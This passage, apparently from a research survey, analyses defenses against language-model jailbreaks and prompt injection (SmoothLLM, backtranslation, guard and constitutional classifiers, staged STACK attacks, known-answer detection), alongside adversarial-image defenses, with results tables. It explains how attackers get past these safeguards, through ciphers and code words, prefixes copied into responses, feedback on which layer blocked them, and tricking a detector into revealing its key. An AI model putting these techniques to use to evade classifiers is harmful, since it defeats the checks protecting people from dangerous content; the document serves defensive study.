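| Meaningless suffix | SmoothLLM | 0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Meaningless suffix | Paraphrasing | 2.6% | 15.3% | 31.6% |
| Fluent rewording | None | 81.6% | 88.3% | 94.9% |
| Fluent rewording | SmoothLLM | 10.2% | 45.9% | 45.4% |
| Fluent rewording | Paraphrasing | 30.6% | 53.6% | 74.0% |

Without a defense, the two attacks were about equally strong. SmoothLLM stopped almost all the suffixes but fewer than half of the rewordings that worked on undefended Vicuna. The 31.6% for suffixes on Guanaco overstates the suffixes' effect, because Guanaco complied with 27.6% of the plain harmful requests after paraphrasing.

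The rewordings did even better against paraphrasing than against SmoothLLM, although Li and colleagues had selected them only for surviving character changes. The two defenses work differently but share the assumption about wording, so one kind of prompt defeats both. However, the attack could make up to 200 attempts per request on Llama 2 and 50 on the other models. A different automatic judge gave higher success rates under both defenses. For SmoothLLM on Llama 2, the rate was 33.7% instead of 10.2%.

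### Inferring the prompt from the response

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, start from the response instead of the prompt. No foreign language is involved. A second language model reads the target model's response and guesses what the user asked:

1. The target model receives the user's prompt S and produces a response O. If O is a refusal, the user gets a fixed refusal message.
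2. The second model reads O and infers a prompt S′ that could have led to it. Its instructions tell it to give the most harmful request if several are possible.
3. A likelihood filter checks whether S′ fits O. If it doesn't, the user gets O unchanged.
4. The target model receives S′ and produces a second response O′.
5. If O′ is a refusal, the user gets the fixed refusal message. Otherwise, the user gets O.

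One example shows how backtranslation differs from paraphrasing. A PAIR prompt instructed GPT-3.5 to play a criminal, plan a theft and begin its reply with specified words. The paraphrase kept all of this in more formal language, and GPT-3.5 still complied. Backtranslation reduced the response to a short request to steal something, which GPT-3.5 refused.

Wang and colleagues expect S′ to reveal the real intent because it comes from the model's response and is "not directly manipulated by the attacker". That is correct, but the attacker can still influence S′ indirectly. The attacker chooses S, the target model computes O from S, and the second model computes S′ from O. No step replaces the attacker's influence with an independent value. The attacker can influence O considerably because target models are trained to follow instructions about the content, format and style of their responses.

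The response O is still harder to use than the prompt, because it must give the attacker the harmful information without leading the second model to a request that the target model would refuse. An attacker can hide a prompt's purpose in a story, but usable instructions for a theft tend to show what they are for. The attacker would need a response whose purpose they can recognise but the second model cannot. Wang and colleagues mention ciphers as a possible example, and attackers face a similar task when they steer a response to fool a guard model.

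The likelihood filter gives attackers another route. It uses the target model to calculate how probable the first N tokens of O would be if S′ had been the prompt:

l = (1/N) · Σ log P(Oᵢ | S′, O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁), summed over i from 1 to N.

If l is below a threshold γ, the defense treats S′ as a bad guess and returns O without further checks. Wang and colleagues set γ to −2, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% per token. An attacker can therefore succeed with a response whose l is below γ, even if the target model would have refused S′. For example, l would be lower if S requested an unusual format that S′ omitted.

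The filter was added because bad guesses were making the defense refuse harmless prompts. With Vicuna, the average quality of responses to ordinary prompts was 6.80 out of 10 without the defense, 6.11 with the defense but no filter, and 6.34 with the filter at γ = −2. The defense stopped 94% of PAIR attacks both without the filter and with γ at −2. With γ at −1, it stopped 90%. But the attacker in this test did not know about the defense, so it had no reason to target the filter.

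The fixed refusal message is a sensible precaution because an attacker who receives it can't tell whether the target model refused S or S′, and so learns less from each failed attempt.

### What happens when the attacker can query the defense

Wang and colleagues used 50 harmful requests in their comparison, so each one counts for two percentage points. A GPT-4 judge rated the harmfulness of every response from 1 to 10, and any rating below 10 counted as a successful defense. The target models were GPT-3.5 and the 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. Vicuna has had little safety training.

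The AutoDAN attack evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm, and the PAP attack rephrases requests as persuasive appeals. "Response check" is a simple defense that asks the target model to rate the harmfulness of its own response. It did not work reasonably well on Llama 2 or Vicuna. The table gives the share of attacks that each defense stopped.

| Attack | Target model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Paraphrasing | Response check | Backtranslation |
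|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient suffix | GPT-3.5 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Gradient suffix | Llama 2 | 66% | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient suffix | Vicuna | 8% | 92% | 84% | 30% | 98% |
| PAIR, unaware of defense | GPT-3.5 | 36% | 70% | 78% | 66% | 88% |
| PAIR, unaware of defense | Llama 2 | 64% | 98% | 90% | 82% | 98% |
| PAIR, unaware of defense | Vicuna | 8% | 76% | 80% | 32% | 94% |
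| PAIR, querying the defense | GPT-3.5 | 36% | 28% | 64% | 46% | 76% |
| PAIR, querying the defense | Llama 2 | 64% | 82% | 54% | 68% | 94% |
| PAIR, querying the defense | Vicuna | 8% | 2% | 4% | 6% | 56% |
| AutoDAN | GPT-3.5 (older version) | 64% | 64% | 72% | 96% | 98% |
| AutoDAN | Llama 2 | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| AutoDAN | Vicuna | 4% | 24% | 30% | 12% | 96% |
| PAP (different GPT-4 judge) | GPT-3.5 | 8% | 20% | 38% | 30% | 70% |

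PAIR provides the clearest comparison because the same attack ran against both the undefended model and the whole defended system. On Vicuna, letting the attacker query the defended system cut defense success from 80% to 4% for paraphrasing and from 76% to 2% for SmoothLLM. Both are slightly below the 8% for undefended Vicuna. The attacker needed only the responses to earlier attempts, not gradients or knowledge of how the defenses worked.

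Backtranslation's defense success rate fell from 94% to 56% in the same test, as successful attacks rose from 3 to 22 out of 50 requests. The response was therefore much harder to steer than the prompt, but still depended on it. The overall figure does not show how many of the 22 attacks came through the likelihood filter and how many succeeded because Vicuna accepted S′. The defense success rate fell less on the models with more safety training, from 88% to 76% on GPT-3.5 and from 98% to 94% on Llama 2. This fits the design, which relies on the target model to refuse a plainly worded S′.

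The test favours the defenses in at least two ways. PAIR had 20 parallel conversations of three rounds each, or at most 60 prompts per request, compared with 800 queries per scenario in Nasr and colleagues' automated search. A response that the judge rated 9 also counted as a success for the defense, although it may have contained most of what the attacker wanted.

The high figures for gradient suffixes and AutoDAN show even less. Both attacks need the probability that the system will produce a chosen output, which is hard to define for a defense with several stages. Wang and colleagues therefore ran them only on undefended models, then tested the finished prompts against each defense. They acknowledge that they did not test white-box attacks aimed at backtranslation, and that their second model may be unable to handle responses in cipher.

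Backtranslation affected ordinary users fairly little. Average response quality fell from 8.71 to 8.60 on GPT-3.5 and from 7.36 to 7.26 on Llama 2, while SmoothLLM reduced it to 7.35 and 5.81, respectively. On Vicuna, backtranslation roughly doubled the time per ordinary prompt, from 42 to 87 seconds. Stopping O′ after 20 tokens, which is usually enough to recognise a refusal, cut this to 50 seconds.

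### Later defenses and tests

A more recent defense, described in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026), randomly alters characters or words in several copies of a prompt. It then repairs each copy with an operation such as spell-checking, translation, summarization or paraphrasing, and takes a vote over the responses. The repair step helps the target model understand ordinary requests. On a test of instruction-following, Vicuna scored 38.1% without a defense, 36.7% with the best version of this defense and 19.8% with SmoothLLM.

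The guarantee in the title has a condition. To stop an attack with probability at least 1 − ε, the target model must refuse a single altered copy with probability

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).

With ten copies and ε = 5%, α must be at least 89%. Lin and colleagues argue that stronger random changes will raise α enough. This is plausible for a fragile suffix, but the theorem does not prove it for every prompt an attacker might choose. Like SmoothLLM's guarantee, this one covers the voting but assumes how much the attacker can influence each copy.

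They also compared static PAIR prompts with PAIR aimed at each defense. The table shows the attack success rates. SemanticSmooth, the third defense listed, uses rewriting operations and a vote, but not the random changes.

| Defense | Vicuna, static | Vicuna, adaptive | GPT-3.5, static | GPT-3.5, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | – | 56% | – |
| SmoothLLM | 52% | 60% | 34% | 40% |
| SemanticSmooth (best version) | 22% | 28% | 24% | 22% |
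| Disrupt-and-Rectify (best version) | 20% | 22% | 12% | 16% |

The adaptive attack gained very little here. It raised attack success against SmoothLLM on Vicuna by 8 points, whereas in Wang and colleagues' test attack success rose from 24% to 98%. The two studies used different sizes of Vicuna, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, the low adaptive figures for the two newer defenses are weak evidence of robustness until someone attacks those defenses with a larger budget or a different method.

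Backtranslation has had less scrutiny than paraphrasing or SmoothLLM. Papers on new defenses still compare against it, for example *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026), but no later study appears to have designed an attack specifically against it, and it was not among the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked. The original PAIR test is therefore still the best evidence on an informed attacker, and the 44% attack success on Vicuna is a minimum, since a stronger search could succeed more often.

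## Guard models that read responses, and layered safeguards

Backtranslation uses the target model's response to guess what the user wanted. A simpler defense gives the response to a guard model, which blocks it if it is harmful. The argument for trusting this check is similar to the one for backtranslation. The target model writes the response, so the guard model never reads anything the attacker wrote. Any trick that worked on the target model stays in the prompt, and the guard model should recognise instructions for making a weapon however the user obtained them.

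The attacker does not directly control the response. But as with backtranslation, they influence it through the prompt, and can influence even its exact words.

### Getting the target model to repeat the attacker's text

In *PRP* (2024), Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues turned this influence into an attack that combines two weaknesses. Some short strings make a guard model judge almost any text after them to be harmless, and an attacker can induce a target model to begin its response with a string the attacker chooses.

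Let f be the target model and G the guard model, with G(r) = 1 if it judges the response r harmful and 0 if not. The defended system returns f(p) if G(f(p)) = 0, and otherwise refuses. Write a·b for text a followed by text b. The attacker needs two strings:

- a universal adversarial prefix Δ, for which G(Δ·r) = 0 for every response r
- a propagation prefix π, for which f(π·p) = Δ·f(p) for every prompt p

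Suppose the attacker already has a jailbreak p₀ that works on the target model, but the guard model blocks the response. If the attacker submits π·p₀ instead, then

G(f(π·p₀)) = G(Δ·f(p₀)) = 0.

The first step follows from the definition of π and the second from the definition of Δ. The system therefore returns Δ·f(p₀), which is the harmful response with some odd text in front.

No real string works for every response or every prompt, so an attack only approximates this. Mangaokar and colleagues searched for Δ by repeatedly swapping its tokens and keeping the changes that made the guard model most likely to call a set of 20 harmful responses harmless. Random swaps worked about as well as swaps guided by gradients. For π they used a few example exchanges that showed the target model the pattern to continue, which required no access to that model. A longer Δ fooled the guard model more often,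 but the target model was less likely to copy it exactly, and the best length was about 15 to 20 tokens.

In the hardest test, the attacker had no access to the guard model either and computed Δ on four small open models. The jailbreaks came from PAP, which rephrases requests as persuasive appeals. The table shows attack success rates with GPT-3.5 as the guard model.

| Target model | No guard, PAP | Guard, PAP | Guard, PAP with PRP |
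|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 66% | 0% | 80% |
| Vicuna 33B | 88% | 12% | 88% |
| Guanaco 13B | 84% | 4% | 84% |

GPT-3.5 had looked like the best guard model against PAP alone. The success rate for Llama 2 is higher with the guard than without it, probably because the examples in π also made the target model more willing to comply. These rates may be too high in absolute terms, since any response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success.

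PRP gets a harmful response past the guard model, but it does not make the underlying model produce one. Gradient-optimised suffixes failed completely on Llama 2 70B, and adding PRP raised their success rate to only 1% or 2%. On Vicuna, the suffixes succeeded 90% of the time without a guard, 14% to 16% with one, and 55% to 73% with both a guard and PRP. The guard models therefore still gave Vicuna some protection, although Mangaokar and colleagues say that PRP always recovered the success rate of the unguarded model.

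PRP also leaves suspicious text in the prompt. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) point out in *STACK* that a classifier that screens prompts could easily block it.

### Checking the prompt and the response separately

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used one classifier to screen the target model's inputs and another to screen its outputs. To produce training data, they wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content, and had a language model generate examples of each. They then translated and paraphrased the examples and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks.

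The output classifier estimates after every token whether the whole response will be harmful, so it can stop a response partway through. The input classifier also protects the output classifier. Sharma and colleagues trained it to block prompts that set up a code, because the output classifier could not decode the response without the prompt.

They were mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, single methods that get detailed answers to nearly all questions in a field. Someone without expertise would need help with many steps to make a weapon, so one answer would be of limited use. They offered up to $15,000 for a method that could get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They submitted 113 reports, but none showed a method that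 got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

One report at first seemed to succeed. The output classifier had correctly flagged the response, but a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the flag. A guard model is effective only if the component that acts on its verdict does so quickly enough.

The prototype that survived this test was impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. It cut the success rate of a fixed set of generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but the bounty program's participants had not attacked this version.

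A public demonstration in February 2025 gave a less favourable result. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days. Four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The successful methods included ciphers and harmless-sounding code words, which exploit the fact that the output classifier does not receive the prompt.

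The participants had some advantages over real attackers. They got feedback from an automatic grader on whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Even so, the demonstration shows how much a result can depend on who the attackers are and how long they try.

### Judging the response together with the prompt

Anthropic's next system addressed this gap. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that still worked on separate classifiers. One splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, scatters them through a longer text and has the target model reassemble them. The other makes the target model disguise its response, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". The attacker can decode the response because they chose the substitutions, but it looks something like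 a recipe to a classifier that sees only the response.

Such disguises also make the target model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 49% and 32.3% under two attacks of this general type. Cunningham and colleagues are not reassured by this, because the gap between the two attack scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce capability even less.

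An exchange classifier replaced the separate classifiers. It reads the prompt first, then checks the response in small batches of tokens as the target model writes it, with the prompt still in context. If the prompt explains a code, the classifier therefore has the same information as the attacker for decoding the response.

With this solution, the original assumption no longer holds, because the guard model now reads text that the attacker wrote. The attacker can therefore attack it directly, without getting the target model to copy anything. McKenzie and colleagues avoided joint classifiers in their own pipeline because a prompt that fools the input classifier might fool a joint classifier too. A developer has to choose between a guard model that lacks context and one that the attacker can write to directly.

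Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems by having people attack them. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets a system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Computation is measured relative to that of the separate classifiers.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
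|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage version | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Production version | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The exchange classifier's rate is less than half that of the separate classifiers, but the counts are very small. If the two systems were equally strong, testers would find two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. The exchange classifier also used a larger model to check responses than the older system did, which may account for some of the improvement. Attacks that got all eight questions answered also took longer against the exchange classifier. The only one took 100 hours, while the four against the separate classifiers took an average of 27 hours.

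The two later systems mainly reduce the compute required. In the two-stage version, a small classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one. Because the first stage never refuses a request itself, it can tolerate many false alarms.

The production version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers that the target model computes internally as it reads and writes. A probe on one open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate model. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the final score combines both:

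z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier).

Anthropic says the safeguards together add roughly 1% to the target model's computing. Testers found no universal jailbreak for this version in about 1,700 hours of attempts.

That result is stronger evidence of what the testers tried than of what is possible. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version either, but expert testers outside the program did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

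### When layers multiply an attacker's work and when they only add to it

All these systems rely on several layers, typically an input check, the target model's own safety training and an output check. The layers are usually compared to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. This introduces a second assumption, that the layers fail independently.

Suppose each of three layers lets through one attack in 100. If the failures are independent, an attack gets through all three with probability

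1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,

so an attacker who tries at random needs about a million attempts on average. This figure can be far too high for two separate reasons.

The first is correlation. Layers trained on similar data may have similar weaknesses, so an attack that gets past one is more likely to get past the next. If an attack has a 1/100 chance of passing the first layer and, having passed it, an even chance of passing each of the other two, its chance of passing all three is 1/100 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one in 400.

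The second reason applies even when there is no correlation. Suppose the attacker learns which layer blocked each attempt and can keep the part of the prompt that worked while changing the rest. They need about 100 attempts to pass each of the three layers, or about 300 in total instead of a million. A fourth layer of the same quality would raise their total only to about 400, compared with 100 million for an attacker who doesn't know which layer blocked each attempt.

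Similarly, a lock with three dials of 100 numbers has a million combinations, but someone who hears a click whenever one dial is right can set each dial in turn.

Cunningham and colleagues measured correlation between layers on about 7,000 exchanges from human testers. They found that the probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. These results are a good reason to build layers that work in different ways. But the exchanges were a fixed set, and even if correlation is low on old attacks, someone can still search for an input that fools both layers. Attackers can also influence the probe, since it uses numbers that the target model computes from the prompt. Anthropic argues that these numbers are much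 harder to manipulate than the model's output, but McKenzie and colleagues cite earlier work that evaded such monitoring.

### Attacking one layer at a time

McKenzie and colleagues, from FAR.AI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested whether an attacker could combine partial solutions. Their target was Qwen3-14B, an open model, guarded by an input classifier and an output classifier. They made both classifiers by prompting Gemma 2, another open model, with instructions and a few examples. This simple setup did better than the open guard models they tried, including Google's ShieldGemma.

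Three existing attacks served as baselines. The strongest, PAP, succeeded on none of the requests in ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful questions about weapons, even with 40 attempts per request. A developer who tested only these attacks would have reported a 0% attack success rate.

Their staged attack, STACK, works on the layers in turn:

1. It rewords the harmful request with PAP to persuade the target model.
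2. It searches for text that makes the input classifier accept these reworded requests.
3. It searches for text that makes the output classifier accept the response, and has the target model repeat that text, as in PRP.

The final prompt combines all three parts. The attacker saw no scores or gradients, only the outcome of each attempt and which layer had blocked it. Against the same pipeline, the best of four versions of the attack succeeded on 71% of the requests. A response counted as a success only if a judge model gave it the highest possible marks, a stricter measure than the one used for PRP.

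The search took far more than 300 attempts, because text that fools a classifier on many different requests is hard to find. One run against the input classifier lasted 1,024 rounds, with 16 candidate texts tried on 16 requests in each round, or about 260,000 checks. The researchers made 20 such runs. The whole search cost about $1,000 in computing, not counting earlier experiments to tune it. The conclusion from the earlier arithmetic still holds, because the attacker could solve each layer separately and then combine the solutions.

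STACK's added text distracted the target model, so the attack did worse than plain PAP when there were no classifiers to get past. Layers can therefore make an attack less effective even when they fail to block it.

McKenzie and colleagues also tried the attack without feedback about which layer had blocked an attempt. They built a separate pipeline from Qwen3, used it to prepare text that fools classifiers, and then used that text against the Gemma 2 pipeline. The attack succeeded on 33% of requests and cost about $30. However, to save time, they checked candidate texts against the individual Gemma 2 classifiers, which a real attacker might not be able to do.

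The test helped the defender by letting the classifiers refuse up to 15% of harmless requests, far more than a commercial service could tolerate. In other respects it was easier for the attacker than a commercial system would be, because the classifiers were small models with no special training and the output classifier waited for the complete response. A classifier that checks the response as it appears would reach harmful content before any misleading text at the end. McKenzie and colleagues could not get misleading text at the start of a response to transfer between pipelines, so they expect the version of the attack without feedback to fail against such a classifier. They also report finding vulnerabilities in the safeguards of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking components separately.

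### Hiding which layer blocked an attempt

The staged attack depends on feedback, so McKenzie and colleagues recommend removing it. At the time of their study, Claude Opus 4's programming interface told users which component had blocked a request, and users of GPT-5 could infer it from indirect clues across several requests. Their proposals are:

- **Make all refusals look alike.** For example, when a classifier blocks a request, the target model can write the refusal, so that it resembles one of its own.
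- **Make all refusals take the same time.** A quick refusal suggests that an early layer was responsible. The system can run a blocked request through the remaining layers anyway, which adds little cost if it blocks few requests.
- **Keep the guard models private.** Attackers can practise on a guard model, or a close relative of it, if the developer publishes its weights or offers it as a separate service.
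- **Make the guard models unusual.** Training on private data, or starting from an unpublished model, makes text prepared on public models less likely to work.

The first two measures are meant to raise the number of attempts an attacker needs from 300 towards a million. They resemble the fixed refusal message in backtranslation and need few resources. But they do not make any single layer harder to fool, and timing differences have been hard to eliminate in other computer systems. The last two measures are aimed at attacks prepared elsewhere, which are harder to prevent. PRP's success against GPT-3.5 with text computed on small open models suggests that privacy alone may not be enough.

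### Independent tests and monitoring across requests

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested the safeguards of several leading developers. According to Computer Weekly, by late 2025 its testers had bypassed the safeguards of every system they examined, but the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models.

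UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, describes a fully automated attack whose only feedback is whether the system blocked each attempt. The attack found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met its bounty program's standard for a universal jailbreak. Thousands of hours of human effort had therefore not shown how well the classifiers would withstand a well-designed automated search.

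The attack is hard to carry out. UK AISI spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. It also took hundreds of thousands of queries. The accounts used against OpenAI's system were exempt from bans, whereas an ordinary account that triggered so many blocks would probably have lost access. Both companies have since added specific countermeasures, but the problem has continued with newer models. CybersecAsia reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within hours, and that OpenAI added further detection systems to GPT-5.6.

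UK AISI doubts that better classifiers would be enough if they check each exchange separately. It recommends monitoring traffic across many requests, since a long search for an attack leaves a pattern of blocked attempts that can't be seen in any single request. Like a limit on attempts, such monitoring works only if attackers cannot escape it by switching accounts. It does much less against an attacker who searches on a different pipeline. The version of STACK prepared this way needed at most 40 queries to the target pipeline for each harmful request.

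## Secrets and randomness the attacker is assumed not to have

When all refusals look alike, an attacker cannot easily tell which layer blocked an attempt. Other defenses rely much more directly on hidden information. They draw a random value or plant a secret signal, and they protect the target model only if the attacker doesn't have it. The hidden value may well be attacker-independent, because nothing the attacker submits can change it, but an attack that works for any value can still succeed.

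### Whether an attack needs the secret

Let r be the hidden value, and let S(x, r) be 1 if the attack input x succeeds when the value is r, and 0 if it fails. An attacker who knows r can choose the best x for it, and succeeds with probability

E_r[max_x S(x, r)],

where E_r is the average over the possible values of r. An attacker who doesn't know r has to settle on one x in advance, and succeeds with probability

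max_x E_r[S(x, r)].

How much a secret protects against a single attempt is the difference between the attacker's chance of success with the secret and without it. For a password of seven random capital letters, those chances are 1 and about one in 8 billion. For MagNet's secret choice of autoencoder, both were close to 1, because a single image could fool nearly all the autoencoders.

To measure the second number, an evaluator has to search for the input that does best across all the values. The MagNet paper did not do this.

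### Attacking the average over random choices

Expectation over transformation is a method for carrying out that search. Suppose a defense applies a random transformation t, drawn from a distribution T, before the classifier f receives the image. The attacker tries to raise the average loss over all the transformations:

J(x) = E_t[L(f(t(x)), y)].

Since T does not depend on x, the gradient of this average is the average of the gradients, which the attacker can estimate from k random draws:

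∇J(x) = E_t[∇ₓL(f(t(x)), y)] ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇ₓL(f(tᵢ(x)), y), summed over i from 1 to k.

At each step, the attacker draws k transformations on their own computer, averages the k gradients and changes the image accordingly. They need to know the distribution T but not which transformation the defender will draw. The defense relies on the draw being independent of the attacker's image, and that independence also makes the formula exact.

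Averaging the gradient over the possible transformations lets an attacker make progress against all of them in this two-pixel example. Suppose the defense applies one of two equally likely transformations, and the gradient of the loss is (1, 2) under the first and (−3, 2) under the second. An attacker who prepares only for the first raises both pixels by ε. The loss then rises by 3ε under the first transformation but falls by ε under the second. The average gradient is (−1, 2), so an attacker who uses it lowers the first pixel by ε and raises the second by ε. The loss now rises under both transformations, by ε rather than 3ε under the first and by 5ε under the second.

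Athalye and colleagues used this method on a defense by Xie and colleagues that randomly resizes and pads each image. The defense enlarges a 299×299-pixel image to a random size of up to 330×330, then places it at a random position on a black 331×331 background. This gives 12,528 possible combinations of size and position.

Xie and colleagues had tested attacks that ignored the defense, attacks on one fixed combination, and attacks on a small fixed set of combinations. The strongest left accuracy at 32.8% on images the classifier had originally labeled correctly. The researchers considered an attack on many more combinations computationally impossible. But an attacker can estimate the average gradient from a fresh random sample at each step, without going through all 12,528 combinations. The earlier attack on a small fixed set had overfitted to that set.

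With expectation over transformation, accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0% at ε = 0.031, and the classifier always gave the wrong label that the attacker had chosen. The attacker never knew which combination the defense would use, but this made almost no difference. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten. An image that worked on 74% of draws would pass that test only about 5% of the time.

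Stochastic activation pruning, a defense by Dhillon and colleagues, randomly switches off neurons in every layer of the classifier, with probabilities that depend on how strongly each neuron responds. Dhillon and colleagues had tested it only against attacks that take a single gradient step, using one random draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over ten draws at each step and fixed a numerical problem caused by dividing by numbers close to zero. Their attack reduced accuracy to 9% at ε = 0.015 and to 0% at ε = 0.031.

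In this case, the image affects the probabilities, so averaging the gradients leaves out part of the true gradient, but the average was still accurate enough for the attack. Under a stricter rule, which counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten, accuracy at ε = 0.031 was below 10%, so randomness made the attack unreliable on at most a small share of images.

Random choices offer more protection when an attack on one draw is of little use against another. Diffusion purifiers come closer to this than random resizing does, which is partly why they have held up better. An evaluator can measure the remaining protection only with an attack that averages over the draws.

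### Trapdoors that give away their signature

A detector can also contain a secret. The Honeypot defense mentioned earlier is an example. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, called each weakness they planted in the classifier a trapdoor, and the defense works as follows:

1. For each label, the defender creates a faint pattern Δ. In most of the experiments, this was five small squares of random noise, blended into the image at 10% strength.
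2. The defender trains the classifier to label ordinary images correctly, but to give any image containing Δ the label that Δ belongs to.
3. The defender records the trapdoor's signature S. This is the average of g(x + Δ) over many images, where g(x) is the list of values that the classifier computes just before its final step.
4. When someone submits an image, the detector compares g(x) with the signature for the predicted label. It flags the image if the cosine similarity, which measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction, is above a threshold.

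The trapdoor is designed to be the easiest way for a gradient-following attack to change the label. With a trapdoor for every label, the detector caught at least 94% of attack images from six standard methods while flagging 5% of clean images. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most about 1%, even in a face recogniser with 1,283 trapdoors.

Shan and colleagues assumed that the attacker has the classifier but not its training data or the detector. They proved that an image whose internal values closely resemble those of a trapdoored image will usually fool the classifier. But the trapdoor adds an easy way to fool the classifier without removing the others, and they acknowledged that their proof does not show that every successful attack resembles a trapdoored image.

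Attempts to remove the trapdoors worked poorly. Even when attackers had the classifier from before the trapdoors were added, the images they prepared with it fooled the trapdoored classifier at most 3% of the time.

Evading the detector worked much better. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, searched for images that the model mislabeled and whose internal values were unlike the signature. The basic version's detector caught 0% of these images when set to flag 10% of clean ones, and its AUC was 0.02. The AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random attack image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. Carlini completed the attack two and a half hours after first looking at the code.

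That attacker knew the signature, but Carlini also showed how to manage without it. The attacker runs an ordinary attack on many images and averages the internal values of the results:

S̃ = average of g(A(x)) over many images x,

where A(x) is the attack image made from x. The defense works only because ordinary attacks produce values close to S, so S̃ is a good estimate of S. The more reliably a trapdoor catches ordinary attacks, the more accurately those attacks reveal its signature. Hiding the detector doesn't prevent this, since the attacker needs only the classifier.

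Shan and colleagues described both attacks in the final version of their paper and tried two countermeasures. One compares only a random 5% of the neurons, and the other uses several trapdoors for each label. On MNIST, comparing randomly selected neurons cut the success rate of the attacker who knew the signature from nearly 90% to 40%. With both countermeasures, the attacker who had to estimate the signatures succeeded less than 40% of the time. Shan and colleagues called these results preliminary.

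An attacker can also average over a random choice of neurons. As described earlier, Bryniarski and colleagues successfully attacked a version with this randomization. Their attack used CIFAR-10 instead of MNIST and assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

### A secret key in the same prompt as the attack

Known-answer detection uses a similar lure for language models. Before a target model reads an email or web page, a separate detection model receives the same text, preceded by an instruction to repeat a secret key and ignore what follows. The detection model should repeat the key if the text is ordinary, but it may follow injected instructions instead, in which case the missing key reveals the attack.

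Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, made this more sensitive by training the detection model to be easier to distract. They alternated between optimising injections to evade the model and retraining the model to catch them. They assume the attacker knows the detection model's parameters and the wording of the instruction, but not the key, which the defender picks at random. They compare this to the standard cryptographic assumption that attackers don't have the key. In their tests, the detector raised almost no false alarms and missed at most 7% of injections.

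Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* that an attacker can get the detection model to output a secret key without knowing it. The key is seven random letters, which the attacker has practically no chance of guessing. But it is in the same prompt as the attacker's text, and the defense needs the detection model to follow instructions in that text. The attacker can therefore refer to the key and tell the model to output it. The same text can tell the target model to do something else, because the target model's prompt contains no request to repeat a key.

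Their analysis divides missed attacks into two kinds. Let ε₁ be the probability that the detection model follows the defender's instruction despite the injection, and ε₂ the probability that it follows the injected one. Then

P(missed attack) = ε₁ + ε₂ · I,

where I is 1 if following the injected instruction produces the key, and 0 if it doesn't. For an ordinary injection, I is 0 and only ε₁ matters. Training the model to be more easily distracted lowers ε₁, but it does so by raising ε₂. Suppose ε₁ is 5% and ε₂ is 90%. The detector then misses 5% of ordinary injections and 95% of those designed to return the key. If the model always follows one instruction or the other, ε₁ and ε₂ add up to 1 and an attacker who can set I to 1 is never caught.

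The comparison with cryptography fails here as well, because in known-answer detection the component that holds the key follows instructions in the attacker's input. A program that checks a password also holds a secret and reads the attacker's input, but it only compares the two.

Choudhary and colleagues wrote their attack by hand, without optimisation or access to the model's parameters. On average, it made the detection model return the key 94% of the time. They then tested seven injected tasks, such as spam detection and grammar correction. The detector caught fewer than 13% of the attacks for six of them and 53.5% for summarization, which had featured in its training. The special training made the detector only about 1% better on existing attacks and up to 88% worse on the new one.

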